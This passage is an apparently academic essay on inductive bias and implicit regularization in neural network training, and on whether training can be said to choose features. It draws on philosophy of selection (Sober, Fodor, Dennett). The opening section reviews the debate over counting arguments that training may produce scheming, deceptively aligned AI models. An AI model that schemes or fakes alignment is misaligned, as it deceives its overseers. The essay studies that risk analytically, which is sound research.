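A related argument is based on how many different goals could lead a model to earn high reward. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* makes it with an analogy to people who follow the Bible. Few do so because they share God's values exactly, but anyone with any aims at all might do so in the hope of a reward. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) applies the same reasoning to deceptive models, which it calls *schemers*. An honest model needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any goal, so there are "more" schemers that training could produce. Carlsmith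 puts less weight on the argument that training favors schemers because they can have simpler goals, since the gain in simplicity seems small.

Belrose and Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. Almost every function that fits those examples is wrong on nearly all of the other hundred million problems, but the trained network could add. Networks can also learn the bad functions. When experimenters rewarded a classifier for failing on new data, they found weights that were close to the ordinary solution and fitted the training data almost perfectly, but did little better than chance on new examples.

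Belrose and Pope think the mistake is to treat every possibility as equally likely. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a classic paradox. Suppose you draw a random chord across a circle. The probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle is one third if you pick two random endpoints, one half if you pick a random point along a radius, and one quarter if you pick a random midpoint. A "random" chord, like a "random" goal, has no definite meaning until someone specifies how it is produced.

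In the discussion that followed Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger and others defended a corrected count, of weight settings or programs instead of functions. This count favours simple functions, as in the abundance explanation, and predicts that networks will generalize, so the addition example no longer refutes it. Another participant asked what counting still contributes once functions are weighted by simplicity. Steven Byrnes answered that counting and simplicity are two views of the same thing, because a program that specifies helpfulness must use bits to do so, whereas one that takes whatever goal is in memory leaves those bits free, and so many versions of it exist. Byrnes accepted that deception also takes extra computation, which counts somewhat against it.

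This reply depends on describing goals in a programming language, and nobody knows whether goals with short descriptions there also have short descriptions in a network's weights. Belrose and Pope also raise the circularity objection that a goal's simplicity can't explain why it is likely if "simple" just means "likely". But their own evidence about networks' biases is thin. For example, they argue that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input does, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. The results on texture showed that this measure doesn't reliably predict which feature a network uses, even in photographs.

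They conclude that the chance of scheming arising on its own is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. This is a much stronger claim than their criticism supports, because refuting an argument for schemers doesn't show that schemers are rare. Carlsmith similarly replied that good generalization reveals some bias in training, but that it remains to be shown whether this bias disfavours schemers.

Belrose and Pope also deny that a model has a true goal behind its behaviour. They treat a goal as a summary of what a system does, and they accuse Fodor of assuming otherwise about frogs and flies. The CoinRun agent, with its two conflicting proxies, partly supports their view. But the agent still ran past the coin. Even if a goal is only a summary, it has to include what the system does in situations that training never covered.

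The participants also disagree about whether CoinRun is relevant. One pointed out that the agent learned to go to the coin when 2 per cent of the coins in training had moved, even though countless strange policies would also have fit that training set. Byrnes replied that a schemer would pass any such test whatever its goal was, and that CoinRun agents are far too limited to scheme. If Byrnes is right, moving coins and cheese can't break this tie, and the result depends only on the learner's bias. To predict it, someone would have to measure how easily a network learns each kind of goal separately, as Scimeca and colleagues did for colour and shape. The two models with the same cheese preferences suggest that the answer would depend on what the network had learned before.

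## Whether training has an unwritten objective that favours simplicity

A network that classifies by colour and one that classifies by shape can have exactly the same loss, but training might respond to more than the loss. Suppose gradient descent behaves as if it were minimizing

$$L(w) + \lambda\, C(w),$$

where $C(w)$ is the complexity of a network with weights $w$ and $\lambda$ sets how heavily complexity counts. Colour and shape would then be equal on the first term only. If the colour rule is simpler, its total is lower, so there was never a real tie and colour won on merit. In Sober's terms, training would select for low complexity, as the toy selects for smallness.

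Since nobody wrote $C$ into the loss, it would be an *implicit objective*, a quantity that training behaves as if it were minimizing. Researchers usually call the effect *implicit regularization*, after the regularization penalties that engineers add to a loss on purpose. One candidate for $C$ is the description length that Marty and colleagues used to predict when networks would switch features. But a quantity can predict where training ends even if training isn't minimizing it. Better evidence comes from cases simple enough for mathematicians to work out what gradient descent does.

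### The maximum-margin theorem

The best-known result in favour of an implicit objective concerns linear classifiers. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied gradient descent with the logistic loss, or one like it, on data that a single straight cut can separate. Infinitely many weight settings classify such data perfectly. The loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the weights never settle. Their direction does settle, and only the direction affects which class the classifier picks. Soudry and colleagues proved that from any starting point, if the learning rate is small enough, the direction approaches that of

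$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_n\, w\cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for every example } n.$$

These are the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. They define the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the closest training examples. Neither the margin nor the size of the weights appears in the loss. Training still leads to this classifier because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its score grows. Late in training, almost all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary, and these determine the direction in which the weights grow.

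For two equally predictive features with strengths 3 and 1, the condition is $3w_1 + w_2 \ge 1$. A classifier that uses only the stronger feature needs a weight of 1/3, which has a square of about 0.11. One that uses only the weaker feature needs a weight of 1, which has a square nine times as large. The smallest possible sum of squares is 0.10, and it comes from using both features, with weights of 0.3 and 0.1. The features then contribute 0.9 and 0.1 to the score, the same ratio of 9 to 1 that gradient descent produced from a start at zero. Minimizing the sum of squared weights would therefore favour the stronger feature without making the classifier rely on it exclusively.

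The theorem also describes a limit that training may never get near. After $t$ steps, the loss falls roughly as $1/t$, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction usually shrinks only as $1/\log t$. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as increasing the size of the weights while slowly rotating their direction. Suppose the weaker feature starts with a weight of 2.2 and the stronger one with zero, and the learning rate is 0.1. The stronger feature contributes twice as much as the weaker one after about 4,800 steps, four times as much after about 400 million, and eight times as much only after more than $10^{77}$. The starting weights can therefore affect the result of any practical training run, even though they stop mattering in the limit.

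For networks with several layers, the known results are weaker. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, restate an earlier theorem about networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Once the loss is low enough, the weights approach a direction that meets the first-order conditions for the largest possible margin relative to the size of the weights. Such a direction is called a KKT point, and its margin may be the largest possible or much smaller. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the result to a much wider class of networks, but also guarantees only a KKT point.

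Lyu and colleagues found one setting where the largest margin and the simplest function coincide. They studied networks with one hidden layer on linearly separable data where every example has a mirror image with the opposite label. Every maximum-margin network then computes a linear function, and training from small weights with vanishingly small steps finds one. But they also showed that, for any linearly separable dataset, adding three suitable points makes training converge to a linear classifier with a smaller margin than the network could have achieved.

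This resembles the result of Shah and colleagues, whose networks did not use the slabs and so had a narrower margin than they could have had. But their margin was a distance in the input space, while the theorems about networks use a margin defined by the output relative to the size of the weights. The two agree for linear classifiers but can differ for networks. Shah and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against input distance as the implicit objective, but it doesn't settle whether the other margin is.

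### Finite steps as an added penalty

A different argument for an implicit objective starts from the size of the steps. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, compared gradient descent with a path that follows the gradient continuously. Over a time $h$, the continuous path moves the weights by $-h\nabla L$ plus a correction of about $\tfrac{h^2}{2}H\nabla L$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A single step with learning rate $h$ leaves the correction out. Since $H\nabla L$ is half the gradient of $\|\nabla L\|^2$, leaving it out has nearly the same effect as following the gradient continuously on a modified loss:

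$$\tilde L(w) = L(w) + \frac{h}{4}\,\|\nabla L(w)\|^2 .$$

Gradient descent behaves as if it had a penalty on places where the loss is steep, and a higher learning rate makes the penalty stronger. As a check, Barrett and Dherin added an adjustable version of this penalty to the loss, which raised the test accuracy of an image network.

A model with two weights shows the effect. The product $ab$ has to equal 6, and the loss is $(6-ab)^2/2$. On the continuous path, $a^2 - b^2$ never changes. Each finite step with learning rate $h$ multiplies it by $1 - h^2(6-ab)^2$, which brings the two weights closer in size. Starting from $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the continuous path ends with weights of overall size 3.80, while a learning rate of 0.1 leads to 3.75. The smallest possible size is 3.46, so the finite steps favour smaller weights only slightly here.

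Barrett and Dherin point out that the penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so the original loss and the modified loss have the same global minima. If colour and shape are exactly tied, a network that follows either one perfectly has zero squared loss, zero gradient and zero penalty. The penalty can affect which of these networks training reaches, because it changes the path, but both have the same modified loss once training is finished. The sign of the effect also depends on the optimizer, since *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) finds that the corresponding term for Adam typically works against small gradients.

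Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, make a stronger case by including the noise from small batches. Their version of the penalty averages the squared gradient over batches:

$$F(w) = L(w) + \gamma\|w\|^2 + \frac{h}{4}\,\mathbb{E}_B\|\nabla L_B(w)\|^2,$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on batch $B$ and $\gamma$ is the strength of an ordinary penalty on large weights. If training really follows $F$, lowering the learning rate should weaken the last term and let the gradients grow. This happened when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate after 100 passes through the data. In their theory, noise and finite steps also rule out most of the different weight settings that would otherwise be equally good, so the outcome can stop depending on the start. But when a network fits every training example exactly under the squared loss, the gradient is zero on every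 batch. The new penalty then vanishes too.

Training with persistent label noise can have an implicit objective that leads to a simple solution. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (Gatmiry, 2024) shows this for stochastic gradient descent with random label noise, on a class of two-layer networks and high-dimensional data. Such training always minimizes *sharpness* among the networks with zero loss. Sharpness measures how strongly the loss curves around a solution. Every neuron ends up responding to the same single linear feature. The theorem depends on the label noise and on certain activation functions, so it doesn't cover ordinary training on tied features.

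Searching for flat solutions doesn't always strengthen the bias towards the easier feature. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, tested an optimizer designed to find flat minima. It moves the weights slightly uphill, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. On images that stack a digit with a photograph, a decoder's error on the photograph, the harder feature, fell from 12.7 per cent with ordinary training to 10.2 per cent. On CelebA, the error on the harder feature fell from 20.9 to 15.1 per cent. Springer and colleagues attribute this to the form of the update, which slows the learning of features the network has already learned well, and not to flatness itself. Decoders measure what a network encodes, which may differ from what it relies on, so the experiment doesn't show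 that flatter solutions rely on harder features.

### A preference that comes from the starting point

An apparent preference for small weights can come entirely from where training starts. Take a model with two weights and a single training example, with inputs 3 and 1 and a target of 10. The loss is

$$(3u + v - 10)^2 .$$

Every point on the line $3u + v = 10$ has zero loss. The gradient is $2(3u+v-10)$ times $(3, 1)$, so each step changes $u$ three times as much as $v$. From $(0,0)$, the weights are $(3t, t)$, and the loss reaches zero when $10t = 10$, so training ends at $(3,1)$. From $(0,4)$, the weights are $(3t, 4+t)$, and the loss reaches zero at $t = 0.6$, so training ends at $(1.8, 4.6)$.

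| Start | End | Size of final weights | Contribution of stronger input | Contribution of weaker input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 9 | 1 |
| (0, 4) | (1.8, 4.6) | 4.94 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| (0, 10) | (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Training that starts at zero, as in the first row, reaches the smallest weights that fit the data. But gradient descent doesn't minimize the size of the weights from every start. A start at $(0,10)$ already has zero loss, so the weights stay there, although they are more than three times as large as necessary. The penalty from finite steps doesn't change this. In this model it equals $10h$ times the loss, so it affects how fast training moves along its path but not where the path ends.

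In all three rows, training minimizes the distance from its starting point. The direction $(3,1)$ is perpendicular to the line of solutions, so training takes the shortest route to that line. Vardi and Shamir (2020) proved in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* that the same holds for any single neuron whose activation function always rises or always falls, as long as training with vanishingly small steps reaches zero loss. But this objective doesn't favour simple or strong features as such. If training starts with a model that uses only the weaker input, the nearest solution may use only the weaker input too.

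Engineers nearly always start networks with small weights, so staying close to the starting weights is much the same as keeping the weights small. A defender of the hidden complexity penalty could point to this overlap, and it does explain why the small-weights description works so often. But dependence on the starting weights also explains why Shah and colleagues' slab-trained network kept using slabs alongside a simpler feature, which a fixed preference for simplicity does not explain.

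### Results against a general implicit objective

Even with a start near zero, the size of the weights may be the wrong quantity. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, studied the task of filling in the missing entry $w$ of the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} w & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The model is a product of two or more matrices, equivalent to a network with several linear layers, and training adjusts the matrices until their product matches the three known entries. A *norm* measures a matrix's size. No norm can stay small unless $w$ stays bounded, and the most common norms are smallest at $w = 0$. But Razin and Cohen proved that, with a probability of at least one half over the random starting weights, $w$ grows without limit as the loss falls, and so does every norm.

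This result also comes from the starting point. Every matrix that fits the data exactly has a determinant of $-1$, but about half of random starts give the product a positive determinant, and training cannot change its sign under the theorem's conditions. From those starts, the network can match the known entries ever more closely only if $w$ keeps growing.

Razin and Cohen suggest that training lowers the *rank* instead, which is the number of independent directions the matrix responds to. At $w = 0$ the matrix stretches its inputs equally in two perpendicular directions. At $w = 10$ it stretches them about 10.1 times in one direction and 0.1 times in the other, so it is close to a rank-1 matrix. Low rank is a kind of simplicity, so training could still favour simplicity even though this result rules out norms as the implicit objective. They also note that implicit regularization depends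 on the model as well as the optimizer.

Vardi and Shamir's main result is more general, but it concerns a much smaller network, a single ReLU neuron trained with the squared loss from zero weights. They asked whether there is a function $R(w)$ such that, whenever training reaches zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss weights with the lowest $R$. They proved that any such function must be constant, except possibly at zero, and a constant function can't favour one solution over another.

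One of their datasets shows why. It has three examples, with inputs $(3,-1,0)$, $(4,2,0)$ and $(0,\gamma,\gamma)$ and labels 16, 18 and 0. The first two examples fix the first two weights at 5 and $-1$. The third fits whenever the neuron's weighted sum is zero or less, which allows any third weight up to 1. So the same weights have zero loss for every positive $\gamma$. But the third weight that training reaches depends on $\gamma$, and is about $-0.04$ when $\gamma = 1$, $-0.11$ when $\gamma = 2$ and $-0.21$ when $\gamma = 5$. If each of these three points minimises $R$ over the same set of solutions, $R$ must be equal at all three. Vardi and Shamir extended this argument to all nonzero weights.

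The size of the weights still approximates what training minimises. Vardi and Shamir proved that the neuron's final weights are at most twice as large as the smallest weights that fit. Earlier work found that training reaches the smallest weights when the inputs are exactly perpendicular. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) studies the more realistic case of high-dimensional random inputs, which are nearly perpendicular, and works out how gradient descent's solution relates to the one with the smallest weights.

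An exact implicit objective may still be possible if it can depend on the data as well as the weights. Vardi and Shamir consider this worth trying if the dependence is simple, but they warn of a trivial version. For each dataset, one can define a function that equals 0 at the weights training produces and 1 at all other weights. Training always minimizes this function, but any other deterministic procedure also minimizes a function defined this way from its own results. An implicit objective explains something only if researchers can state it without first running the training, and if the same quantity works across many datasets.

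### Simple results without a complexity cost

If more weight settings produce simple functions than complex ones, training can arrive at simple functions even when the learning rule doesn't favour them. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) analyses an idealized form of guess-and-check, in which every weight setting that fits the training data is equally likely. Suppose a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can compute the true function, and the learner uses a larger network of width $W$ and depth $D$. With $n$ training examples, the learner's error is at most about $wdWD/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound is therefore lower when a smaller network can compute the true function, even though the rule doesn't search for one. This is because a huge number of the large network's weight settings reproduce the small network, and with enough data they vastly outnumber the settings that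 fit the training examples but generalize badly.

One can always restate such a result as a penalty by giving each function the value $-\log_2 P(f)$, where $P(f)$ is again its probability under random weights. A random learner then returns low-penalty functions most often, but it does not minimize the penalty. If the shape rule's penalty were ten bits higher than the colour rule's, a random learner would still return the shape rule about once in a thousand runs, whereas a learner that minimized the penalty never would. Ten training runs, the number Scimeca and colleagues used for each type of network, are too few to distinguish the two learners.

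### Minimizing a quantity and representing it

A soap film on a wire frame settles into a shape with a small area and returns to that shape after a slight push, so it minimizes area, although nothing in it measures area. A training program represents the loss as well as reducing it, because it contains a formula for the loss and uses its gradient at every step. The least-squares run from $(0,0)$ neither represents nor reduces the size of the weights. The size rises from 0 to 3.16 during training, and the final weights happen to be the ones that a search for small weights would have found.

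Stopping a run early can make the resemblance even closer. If training from $(0,0)$ stops at $(2.7, 0.9)$, the weights are exactly those that minimize

$$(3u+v-10)^2 + 1.11\,(u^2+v^2),$$

although no such penalty was in the program. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, use this kind of match to estimate implicit penalties. At the point where training stopped, they look for a penalty whose gradient cancels what remains of the loss gradient. The method recovered the known effect of early stopping and measured a similar effect of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Rudoler and colleagues caution that a matching penalty need not have been used in training, and that the match establishes only that the two procedures are equivalent on the training set. For tied features this is a serious limitation, because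 a colour network and a shape network are also equivalent on the training set.

The evidence supports different descriptions for different quantities:

| Quantity | Does training lower it? | Does the program represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Yes | Yes |
| Loss plus a penalty on large weights, when engineers add one | Yes | Yes |
| Sharpness, with label noise | Yes, in some two-layer networks | No |
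| Distance from the maximum-margin direction, in linear classifiers | Yes, but extremely slowly | No |
| Size of the weights, in least squares from zero | No, the result only looks that way | No |

No row describes a general complexity penalty in ordinary training. The evidence supports saying only that training behaves as if it had one, and only in some settings. The quantity that training appears to optimize also differs between settings, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) reviews results in which even the kind of margin depends on the optimizer. So it is too strong to claim that the simpler feature always prevails because it scores better on an implicit objective. That may be true where a particular implicit objective exists and favours that feature.

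The second row is common in practice, because engineers often use *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Adding a penalty of $0.01(u^2+v^2)$ to the least-squares example sends all three starts to about $(3,1)$ if training runs long enough. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, connects such a penalty to simplicity in a precise sense. For a Transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly and stores its weights with limited precision, the smallest weights that compute a function $f$ have a size, suitably measured, that approaches

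$$\frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

as $K(f)$, the length of the shortest program for $f$, grows. The best possible solution under weight decay would then be close to the simplest program that fits the data. But the theorem concerns that best solution, and gradient descent may not find it. It also holds only as programs become very long, so it can't settle whether colour costs less than shape. And what the training program represents in this case is still the size of the weights. Nothing in it calculates the length of a program.

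## Whether breaking a tie counts as choosing a target

The evidence doesn't support a general implicit objective that favours simplicity, but it is still natural to say that training chooses the simpler of two tied features. Scimeca and colleagues put the word "choose" in their title. An argument that training literally chooses has three premises:

1. In an exact tie, the training data favour neither feature.
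2. Training regularly ends with a network that relies on the same one of the two.
3. A process that regularly ends on one of several options that its data leave open chooses that option.

If all three are true, training chooses the simpler feature, and it seems a short step to calling that feature training's target.

### Do the premises hold?

The labels give no evidence for colour over shape, so the data favour neither feature if "favour" means giving evidence for it. The argument needs this meaning, because it is about what the evidence leaves open. The premise would be false if "favour" meant making a feature easier to learn, because colour and shape are not equally prominent in the images. Hermann and colleagues changed which feature a network relied on by enlarging a circle, without making either feature more predictive.

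The regularity has limits. When a linear coordinate competed with slabs, Shah and colleagues' networks relied on the linear one every time, but when all the coordinates were 5-slabs, which one they relied on depended on the random starting weights. When a digit competed with a single pixel, changing the optimizer reversed the result. The regularity is therefore a property of a particular combination of features, architecture and optimizer. This makes it unclear what would be doing the choosing, since a single training run happens once and has no regularities, and the recipe behind it is only a set of instructions.

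The third premise is the weakest. Suppose a ten-metre stretch of ground has two equally deep valleys, separated by a ridge eight metres from the left end. A ball dropped at a random point rolls into the left valley four times out of five, and a ball always dropped near the left end rolls there every time. The depth of the valleys doesn't determine where the ball stops, and the ball regularly stops in the same one, but nobody would say that it chose the left valley. Training is fairly similar. Scimeca and colleagues found that solutions using the preferred features lie in flatter parts of the loss surface and take up far more of the weight space than solutions using the other features.

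The objection that a ball has no data doesn't apply to a program that reads a spreadsheet of training examples from left to right and uses the first column that predicts every label. If colour is in column A and shape is in column B, the program always uses colour, but it would always use shape if the columns were swapped. It regularly settles on one of the options its data leave open. If that counts as choosing, and Mitchell was right that no learner can generalize without a bias, then every learner with a stable bias is a chooser, and "chooses" means only "generalizes in a consistent way". That use of the word is harmless in a title, but it gives us no reason to think that the program aims at column A.

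But being mechanisms can't be why the ball and the program don't choose, since human brains are presumably mechanisms too. In a debate on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2007), Daniel Dennett accused Fodor of assuming that a scientific account of the mind as a mechanism would leave no room for values. Dennett thinks we can have both. If he is right, the ball must lack something more specific than freedom from physical causes.

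### Buridan's ass and the bowl of candies

In an old story named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, an ass stands midway between two equal bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either one. People can act without such a reason. In an example from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, someone offers you a bowl of seemingly identical candies and lets you take only one. You want a candy, so you take one, though you have no reason to take that one over the others. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit calls this *picking*. She reserves *choosing* for cases where a person has a reason and therefore a preference, and cites Leibniz, who held that there can be no choice between absolutely indifferent things.

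*Picking vs. Choosing* quotes a definition from an earlier paper co-written by Sidney Morgenbesser, which says that people choose among alternatives when what they do is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them". People pick when the reasons on each side are equal, even if the decision is serious, as when a doctor has two equally good drugs for a dangerous illness.

Someone who picks from the bowl has the target of getting a candy, but the particular candy they end up with is not a further target. Suppose training were an agent that wanted a low loss. In an exact tie, colour and shape would be like two identical candies, and the agent would pick colour without choosing it. So even if training is an agent, the argument doesn't show that colour is its target.

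Regularity doesn't change this. A person who always takes the candy nearest their right hand is completely predictable, but may do so because of the length of their arm. Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes causes, which are physical, from motives, which are psychological, and reasons, which are logical. Colour's greater prominence in the pixels looks like a cause in this sense. Picking can also be random. *Buridan's Ass and Other Dilemmas* describes a solution, inspired by Alan Turing, in which humans have evolved a mental module that breaks such ties by picking an action at random. Random starting weights similarly broke ties among Shah and colleagues' 5-slabs.

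But perhaps the person simply likes candies on the right. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking from acting on a brute desire, following a hunch, or tossing a coin. Someone with a brute desire can't justify it, but they aren't indifferent either. If an inductive bias is like a brute desire for simple features, then training has a preference, and "chooses" may be the right word. If the bias is more like the length of an arm, training only picks. Which comparison fits depends on what makes a bias count as a preference.

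### Stricter conditions for choosing

Someone who wants a red car looks for red whatever the size of the car. If the dealer sells the first one, they go and find another. A blue car would disappoint them, and the easiest way to predict what they will do is to know what they want. This suggests four conditions for saying that a process has chosen a feature as its target:

- The process responds to the feature as such, and not to something that happens to accompany it.
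- The process returns to the feature after a disturbance.
- The process can fail by its own standard.
- Talk of aims predicts the process better than other descriptions do.

One condition is that the network responds to the feature as such, which matches the difference between selection of a trait and selection for it. When experimenters separated colour from what usually accompanies it, the preference for colour often disappeared. Networks relied less on a circle's colour when the circle was small. The maze agents that seemed to prefer yellow were responding to brightness in the image's red or green channel.

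Training comes closer to responding to a feature's *strength* itself. With features of strength 3 and 1, the number 3 appears in the update. But strength matters much less under Muon, so the supposed target would change with the optimizer, and "what training aims at" would only describe how the update rule works.

**Returning after a disturbance.** Scimeca and colleagues' colour networks meet this condition, since further training led them back to colour even after large random changes to their weights. But a ball in a valley also rolls back after a push, even a large one if the valley is wide, so returning does not by itself show that something has a target. Other disturbances did not lead to a return. The networks that Shah and colleagues first trained on slabs kept using them after a simpler coordinate became available.

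Removing the preferred feature is more informative. When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour from the tied features, the networks used size, and when they removed ethnicity from those of the face photographs, the networks used gender. Shah and colleagues' networks learned the slabs perfectly once the linear coordinate was gone. Training reached the same low error with a different feature, which suggests that the preferred feature was not its target. We would expect a process with a target to reach the same end by different means, and here the end is low loss and the features are the means.

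Training can fail to reach a low loss, for instance when the learning rate is too high. But suppose that 99 runs end up relying on colour, one ends up relying on shape, and all 100 have zero loss. The odd run hasn't failed at anything, because every number the program computes to measure success is as good as in the other runs. Fodor made a similar point about natural selection when he asked whether Mother Nature could intend to select for a trait and fail.

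Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini raised the same issue about Sober's toy. They objected that a sieve doesn't determine whether it selects for being small or for being big, because a cook who sieves flour wants the smallest objects and a prospector who pans for gold wants the largest. Sober agreed, and said he had stipulated that the aim was to reach the bottom. He added that nobody needs to stipulate an aim for natural selection, because it favours traits that help survival and reproduction. In training, the engineers stipulate the aim when they write the loss, which contains nothing about colour or shape.

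**Predicting behavior from goals.** *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the *physical stance*, you use the laws of nature to work out what its circuits will do. From the *design stance*, you follow its program and assume that each part works as intended. From the *intentional stance*, you assume that the computer has certain goals and information and work out the most rational move. Dennett thought that the best chess computers were already too complex to predict in the first two ways, so a human opponent had to use the intentional stance. The prediction didn't depend on whether the computer *really* had beliefs and desires.

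On this very permissive view, as *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) summarizes it, any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict what it does by assuming that it is rational. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that the object's internal workings don't matter, and notes that evolutionary theory uses the same strategy. So we can't rule out a training process just because it consists of repeated arithmetic.

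But Dennett also says that the strategy is useful only when we have some reason to think the system is optimally designed and when prediction from the other stances is impractical. Training on tied features fits neither condition well. If training were optimal at minimising error, it would have found the perfect rule in Shah and colleagues' data when the linear coordinate was only 95 per cent predictive. If it were optimal at finding simple rules, it would have used the single pixel under ordinary gradient descent. Other methods of prediction also work well. Marty and colleagues used learning curves for single features to predict accurately when networks would switch features, and the claim that training "wants" simple features would not improve that prediction.

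Dennett accepted that one can treat even a thermostat as wanting the room to be at 65 degrees. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks that we should describe something this way only if doing so unifies facts that a mechanical description leaves scattered. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory input, and a physiologist would probably find nothing that all these behaviours share and other behaviours lack. Describing them all as looking for food unites them. A thermostat has one mechanism that covers every case, so saying that it has desires adds nothing. Gradient descent is like the thermostat, since the same update rule accounts for the results with the linear coordinates, the digits and the coloured shapes.

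Whether the trained network has a goal is a separate question. Dennett points out that if a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without knowing anything about its training. It may be just as useful to describe the simulated mouse that runs to the corner of every maze as having an aim. But even if that mouse has a goal, the training process need not have had the goal of producing such a mouse.

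A computer program could meet these conditions. The outer loop that Teney and colleagues used to tune an activation function for photographs responded to how well networks used photographs. It could correct a drift back towards the digits, and a score measured whether it succeeded. It came much closer to having the photograph as a target than ordinary training does, but the experimenters had given it that target by choosing which images to use for the score. A smaller tie also remained within the photographs, because the loop could not distinguish between parts that always occurred together.

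### What each position gets right

Sober treats selection for a trait as a causal fact that needs no chooser. Biologists can test for it even when two genes always occur together, by disabling one gene, then the other, then both, and comparing the results. Experiments on tied features have much the same design. Shah and colleagues removed the linear coordinate, and Hermann and colleagues made one feature stronger while keeping its predictivity fixed. These experiments show that a feature's strength and simplicity can cause a network to rely on it.

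Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also demanded a mechanism that connects a trait's causing success to selection for that trait. Sober replied that there can't be one, because these are the same fact described in two ways. Likewise, once experiments have shown that a network came to rely on colour because colour was the stronger feature, there is no separate act of selection left to discover.

But this position does not fully support the claim that training selects for the simple feature. If colour wins because it fills more of the image, training selects for filling more of the image, and colour comes along with it, as green does in the toy. Simplicity is the cause only where a simpler rule makes the feature easier to learn. That seems true of the linear coordinate, but it is not true of the pixel that lost to the handwritten digit.

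Fodor would deny that there is any such fact without a mind or a law to ground it. In *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, Harnad (2009) summarizes Fodor's view as the claim that only minds can select, and defends Darwin against it. Fodor's doubts about laws of selection came from cases like camouflage. Being green helps to hide a creature only against a green background, and even then it may hide the creature from potential mates. Evidence from networks gives these doubts some support. Which of two features a network relies on can depend on the optimizer, the size of the object and what the network learned earlier, so there is no law that networks rely on colour over shape.

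Sober answers that a law can include context. The gravitational force on the Earth depends on the Sun, the Moon and every star, but this only means that the law of gravity needs many placeholders. Evolutionary biology has such laws. In R. A. Fisher's model of sex ratios, if a population of a certain kind has more males than females, there will be selection for producing daughters. Fazla and Hashemi's theorem about shortcuts has a similar form, with placeholders for each feature's strength and the shortcut's predictivity. It covers an idealized case, but it also applies to combinations of features that nobody has tried, which Fodor thought no generalization about selection could do.

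Gradient descent also differs from natural selection as Fodor describes it, because a gradient can separate two equally predictive features, while selection cannot separate his two frogs. The gradient measures how much the loss would fall if each weight moved a little, so every training step depends on facts about what would happen with different weights on the same images. But Fodor needed facts about what would happen in different circumstances, such as with pellets in place of flies. The gradient can distinguish a strong feature from a weak one, but it contains no information about which feature would still work on a blue triangle.

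Dennett holds that talk of aims can describe a system well even if no hidden chooser is behind it. *Granny versus mother nature*, a reply to Fodor, argues that Darwin's theory explains how meaning can arise in small steps from a process that represents nothing. Dennett treats taking the intentional stance as a practical decision, and he expects people to change stances with their role. Someone playing against a chess computer, someone redesigning it and someone repairing it each do best with a different stance. In the same way, "the network will go for the easiest cue" is a useful rule for someone checking a dataset for shortcuts, but a poor one for someone changing the optimizer, who needs to know what makes a cue easy.

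The remaining position is that the designers do the choosing, since they pick the architecture and the data. They have minds, so they can satisfy Fodor's strictest requirement. But Fodor's zinnia breeder may not know that the best-priced flowers have the biggest roots, in which case she can't be selecting for roots. Similarly, designers who train a triangle detector on red triangles choose images that lead the network to use colour, without choosing colour itself. Fodor illustrates the difference with Jack in the nursery rhyme, who intended to climb the hill but not to fall down it.

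Whether leaving a tie to training counts as choosing can depend on what people know. Scimeca and colleagues found that their networks preferred ethnicity in face photographs, and warned that people may need to intervene in training to keep such networks fair. If a company knows about this preference and still trains a network on photographs in which ethnicity always matches the label, it could predict how the tie would be broken. The company may not be aiming for a network that uses ethnicity, but it can't treat the result as an accident. People who know about a tie and add images to break it, whether for a paint factory or a triangle detector, are choosing a feature in the full sense.

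### Does gradient descent select at all?

Sober's account applies to training only if training involves selection, and it isn't obvious that it does. Natural selection works on a population of differing members, some of which leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent works on a single network. It calculates the next set of weights directly from the gradient, so it doesn't try several versions and discard the worse ones.

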